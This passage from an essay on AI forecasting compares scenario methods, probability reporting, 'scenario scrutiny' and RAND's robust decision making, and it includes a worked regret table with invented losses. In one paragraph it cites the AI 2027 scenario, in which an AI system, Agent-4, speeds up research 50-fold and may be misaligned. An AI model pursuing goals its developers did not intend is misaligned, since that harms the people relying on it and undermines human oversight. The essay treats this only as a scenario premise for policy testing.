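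Inviting reviewers is also a weaker check than publishing a draft for anyone to criticize, which the climate scenario designers did. Sarma and colleagues complain that single teams produce most of the influential AI forecasting models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. They recommend paying people to look for ways the models could fail. The AI 2027 team revised its first model after titotal, working alone and uninvited, looked for flaws in it.

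### Where to put the numbers

Probabilities are most useful for claims that someone can later score. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives probabilities for claims of this kind, and *AI 2027* included enough dates and figures for its authors to grade its accuracy. The official scenario sets contain hardly any such claims, though they easily could. For example, the UK team could estimate how likely AI is to complete month-long software projects by 2030, without giving any scenario a probability.

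This would also avoid a problem with the UK scenarios, which the Government Office for Science describes as "not mutually exclusive". The future could combine parts of several, or begin as one and turn into another. The probabilities of the five therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and forecasters cannot use the law of total probability to combine them. A question about month-long projects, by contrast, has one answer. The drawback is that forecasters may come to favour questions that are easy to score, and benchmark results are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

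Forecasters should report likelihood and confidence separately, as the IPCC tries to. Sarma and colleagues do something similar when they rate the robustness of signals as high for trends in computing power, medium for scaling laws and low for specific dates for human-level AI. An AI forecaster could write "20 per cent, low confidence, based on two surveys", and readers would know that the figure might change a lot. Two scales are harder to use than one, though, and even IPCC authors have used theirs inconsistently.

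Anyone who calls a scenario "plausible" should say how low a probability would rule it out. CFG discarded as unrealistic any US–China arms race in which AI cannot yet speed up AI research at least threefold. Readers can't tell how improbable CFG considered such a race, and a defence ministry might want to plan for even a small chance of one. A stated threshold will start arguments and look more exact than the judgement behind it, but it will also show people when they disagree about what to rule out.

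Teams that give their scenarios no weights should say whether they consider them equally likely, because some readers will assume they do. Ranking the scenarios would help, but readers could start treating the top-ranked one as the default. Publishing two or three sets of weights, each from a named person, avoids both problems but makes the report longer and messier.

Forecasters should treat agreement between forecasts as carefully as agreement between climate models, because counting models or experts as votes exaggerates the evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. But many people who answer the surveys or trade in the markets have probably read about the models. Sarma and colleagues also write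 that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead to shared errors. Anyone who cites agreement in a report should list the data, authors and reviewers the forecasts share, even if this makes the report's evidence look weaker.

Detail isn't evidence for a scenario either, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it can make one seem more likely. Readers also can't tell from a scenario alone which details its writers are sure of, or which ones the argument depends on. The team used footnotes and expandable boxes in *AI 2027* to help with this. Cutting the detail would have a drawback, because writers often discover that a plan makes no sense when they work out the particulars.

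### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project wants policy advocates to use detail in this way. It proposes "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI tries to write a plausible scenario where the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether any government or company in the story would do better by acting differently.

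Some proposals are little more than slogans. A plan to "beat China" to human-level AI, for example, needs to cover what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Others rely on a poor comparison with the past. Retraining workers helped after earlier waves of automation, but it will achieve little if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for.

The team also caught a mistake of its own while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop this technology, and moved the technology up its list of real priorities. This is good evidence that the method can improve a plan, though it is a single case chosen by the method's advocates.

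The significance of a failed test depends on the scenario. The team tests a hypothetical law that makes AI companies liable for harm against *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's Agent-4 is speeding up research 50-fold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A lawsuit would hardly affect what happens next in that scenario. But if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still be there afterwards, and liability could make companies more careful. The team accepts this and says that the test suits grand plans better than modest measures.

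Passing the test proves even less, because the policy's advocate decides what happens in the scenario. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which rules out hopeless bids but doesn't guarantee a good building. A stricter version would have an opponent of the policy write the scenario.

One reader of the proposal also objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may mislead. The team replied that it uses incentives as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major government acts against its own interests, that counts against the plan but doesn't rule it out. Another reader pointed out that every such story assumes somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause. Writers should name that person or body, since many plans could fail for lack of one.

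The team says perhaps the biggest danger of writing a scenario is becoming too attached to it. Even a best guess may be unlikely to come true, so a policy also has to work in other plausible futures.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND developed a method for testing a plan in hundreds of worlds at once. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. The method has four steps:

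1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for what the failures have in common.
4. Everyone compares the plans' costs and weaknesses, improves the plans and repeats the process until they settle on one that does well across a wide range of futures.

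In 2005 a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. RAND found that the plan performed poorly only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

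The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large. That change cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30 in 200 cases. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and storage, which failed in 25. Residents who doubted climate change could support this plan, because nobody had to agree on how likely a dry future was. The original plan's 120 failures do not mean that it had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the cases were not weighted by how likely they were.

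Lempert and colleagues also describe how the method exposed a hidden default assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied this and 16 other assumptions, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other level of compensation.

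RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses. The method is harder to apply to AI risk because no tested model can calculate the harm in step 2. Officials can still do a small version by hand, using their own estimates of the losses.

#### An example with three plans

Suppose a government is choosing how much to prepare for advanced AI. The table gives invented losses for each plan, including the cost of preparation. A plan's "regret" in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any plan has in that future.

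| Plan | Stalled progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 20 | 90 | 75 |
| Moderate preparation | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Maximum preparation | 40 | 25 | 15 | 40 |

If progress is fast, waiting loses 90 and maximum preparation loses 15, so the regret from waiting is 75. The largest regret from maximum preparation is 40, which occurs if progress stalls. Moderate preparation is never more than 25 worse than the best choice, so a government that wants to limit its worst regret would choose it and would not need probabilities to do so.

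A government that prefers to minimise its expected loss does need probabilities, but they can be rough. Let p be the probability of fast progress, and suppose the other two cases are equally likely. The expected losses are

moderate preparation: 10 × (1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p

maximum preparation: 32.5 × (1 − p) + 15p = 32.5 − 17.5p

Maximum preparation has a lower expected loss than moderate preparation only when p, the probability of fast progress, is above 22.5 ÷ 47.5, or about 47 per cent. Waiting has an expected loss of 10 + 80p, which is higher than that of moderate preparation unless fast progress is impossible. One official might put fast progress at 15 per cent and another at 35, and both would still choose moderate preparation.

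The threshold depends somewhat on the other two cases, falling to 37.5 per cent if a stall is impossible and rising to about 55 per cent if steady progress is impossible. Officials choosing between moderate and maximum preparation need to argue about how likely a stall is only if their estimates fall between those figures. A likely stall can also favour waiting, which has the lowest expected loss if steady progress is impossible and p is below about 17 per cent. The analysis uses probabilities at the end, to test when to abandon the chosen plan, as Lempert and colleagues recommended for climate policy in 2004.

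The losses need at least as much justification. Sarma and colleagues note that the losses from preparing too much are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the research that a bad rule prevented. Others might say the table exaggerates them. If maximum preparation lost only 20 in a stall instead of 40, the threshold would fall from 47 to about 33 per cent.

The option with the smallest worst regret also depends on which futures the table includes. Without the stalled case, maximum preparation has a worst regret of 15 and moderate preparation still has 25, so the recommendation changes to maximum preparation. A department that leaves out slow scenarios, as the UK's health department did, could therefore reverse its conclusion. Lempert and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, and advised reviewers to ask which plausible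 futures and plans the analysts had left out.

The government might also do better with a plan that it can change, as the water agency did. Suppose it prepared moderately and spent 2 more on watching for signs of fast progress. If it saw them early enough to step up its preparations, its total loss under fast progress would fall from 40 to 25. The losses would then be 12, 12 and 25, and the worst regret only 12. If the signs came too late to help, the loss under fast progress would be 42 and the worst regret 27, slightly worse than without watching. Sarma and colleagues warn that this could happen if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, because governments may have to make their biggest decisions before they have the evidence.

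### Should AI have a shared set of scenarios?

Climate researchers can combine a study of harvests with a study of floods because both start from the same few scenarios. AI researchers can rarely do this, because a team estimating job losses under "fast progress" and a team estimating cyberattacks under the same label may have imagined quite different systems.

The Government Office for Science hopes its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for the whole UK government, from which departments can develop more detailed ones. CFG took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group in which researchers criticise one another's drafts without having to use the same scenarios.

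A common set could narrow people's thinking. Carbon removal came to look inevitable after appearing in many scenarios, and researchers kept using RCP8.5 partly to compare their results with older ones. Katzke also argues that no single list of uncertainties is right for every purpose. A company planning its safety research may care most about how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend, while a competition lawyer wants to know how many companies are at the frontier.

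The set would also go out of date. In 2024, researchers argued that the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) behind the climate scenarios needed to take better account of AI, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). The University of Denver's *Scenario Evolution Process* page describes a review of the SSPs that runs from 2026 to 2030 and could lead to anything from a minor update to a complete redesign. A review that long would be too slow for AI, since the OECD's stall scenario was out of date within about four months of its cutoff. The UK team wrote its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, so it was already old when it appeared.

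Frequent updates are politically risky because opponents can present any revision as an admission of error. In May 2026, after RCP8.5 was retired, RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* complained that people were misrepresenting a normal update in bad faith. A fixed schedule would help, because it is harder to call a revision a retreat if its date was announced a year earlier.

These objections are strong against a shared set of stories but weaker against a shared set of inputs. AI researchers could agree on three or four paths for computing power and on definitions of terms such as "automated AI research", then leave each team to write its own account of what follows. Each version of the set could be numbered and expire after six months, and teams could rerun one old version when they need a comparison. A study using the set should also include at least one future from outside it. Teams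 would lose some time to the reruns and some freedom to define "fast" to suit their story.
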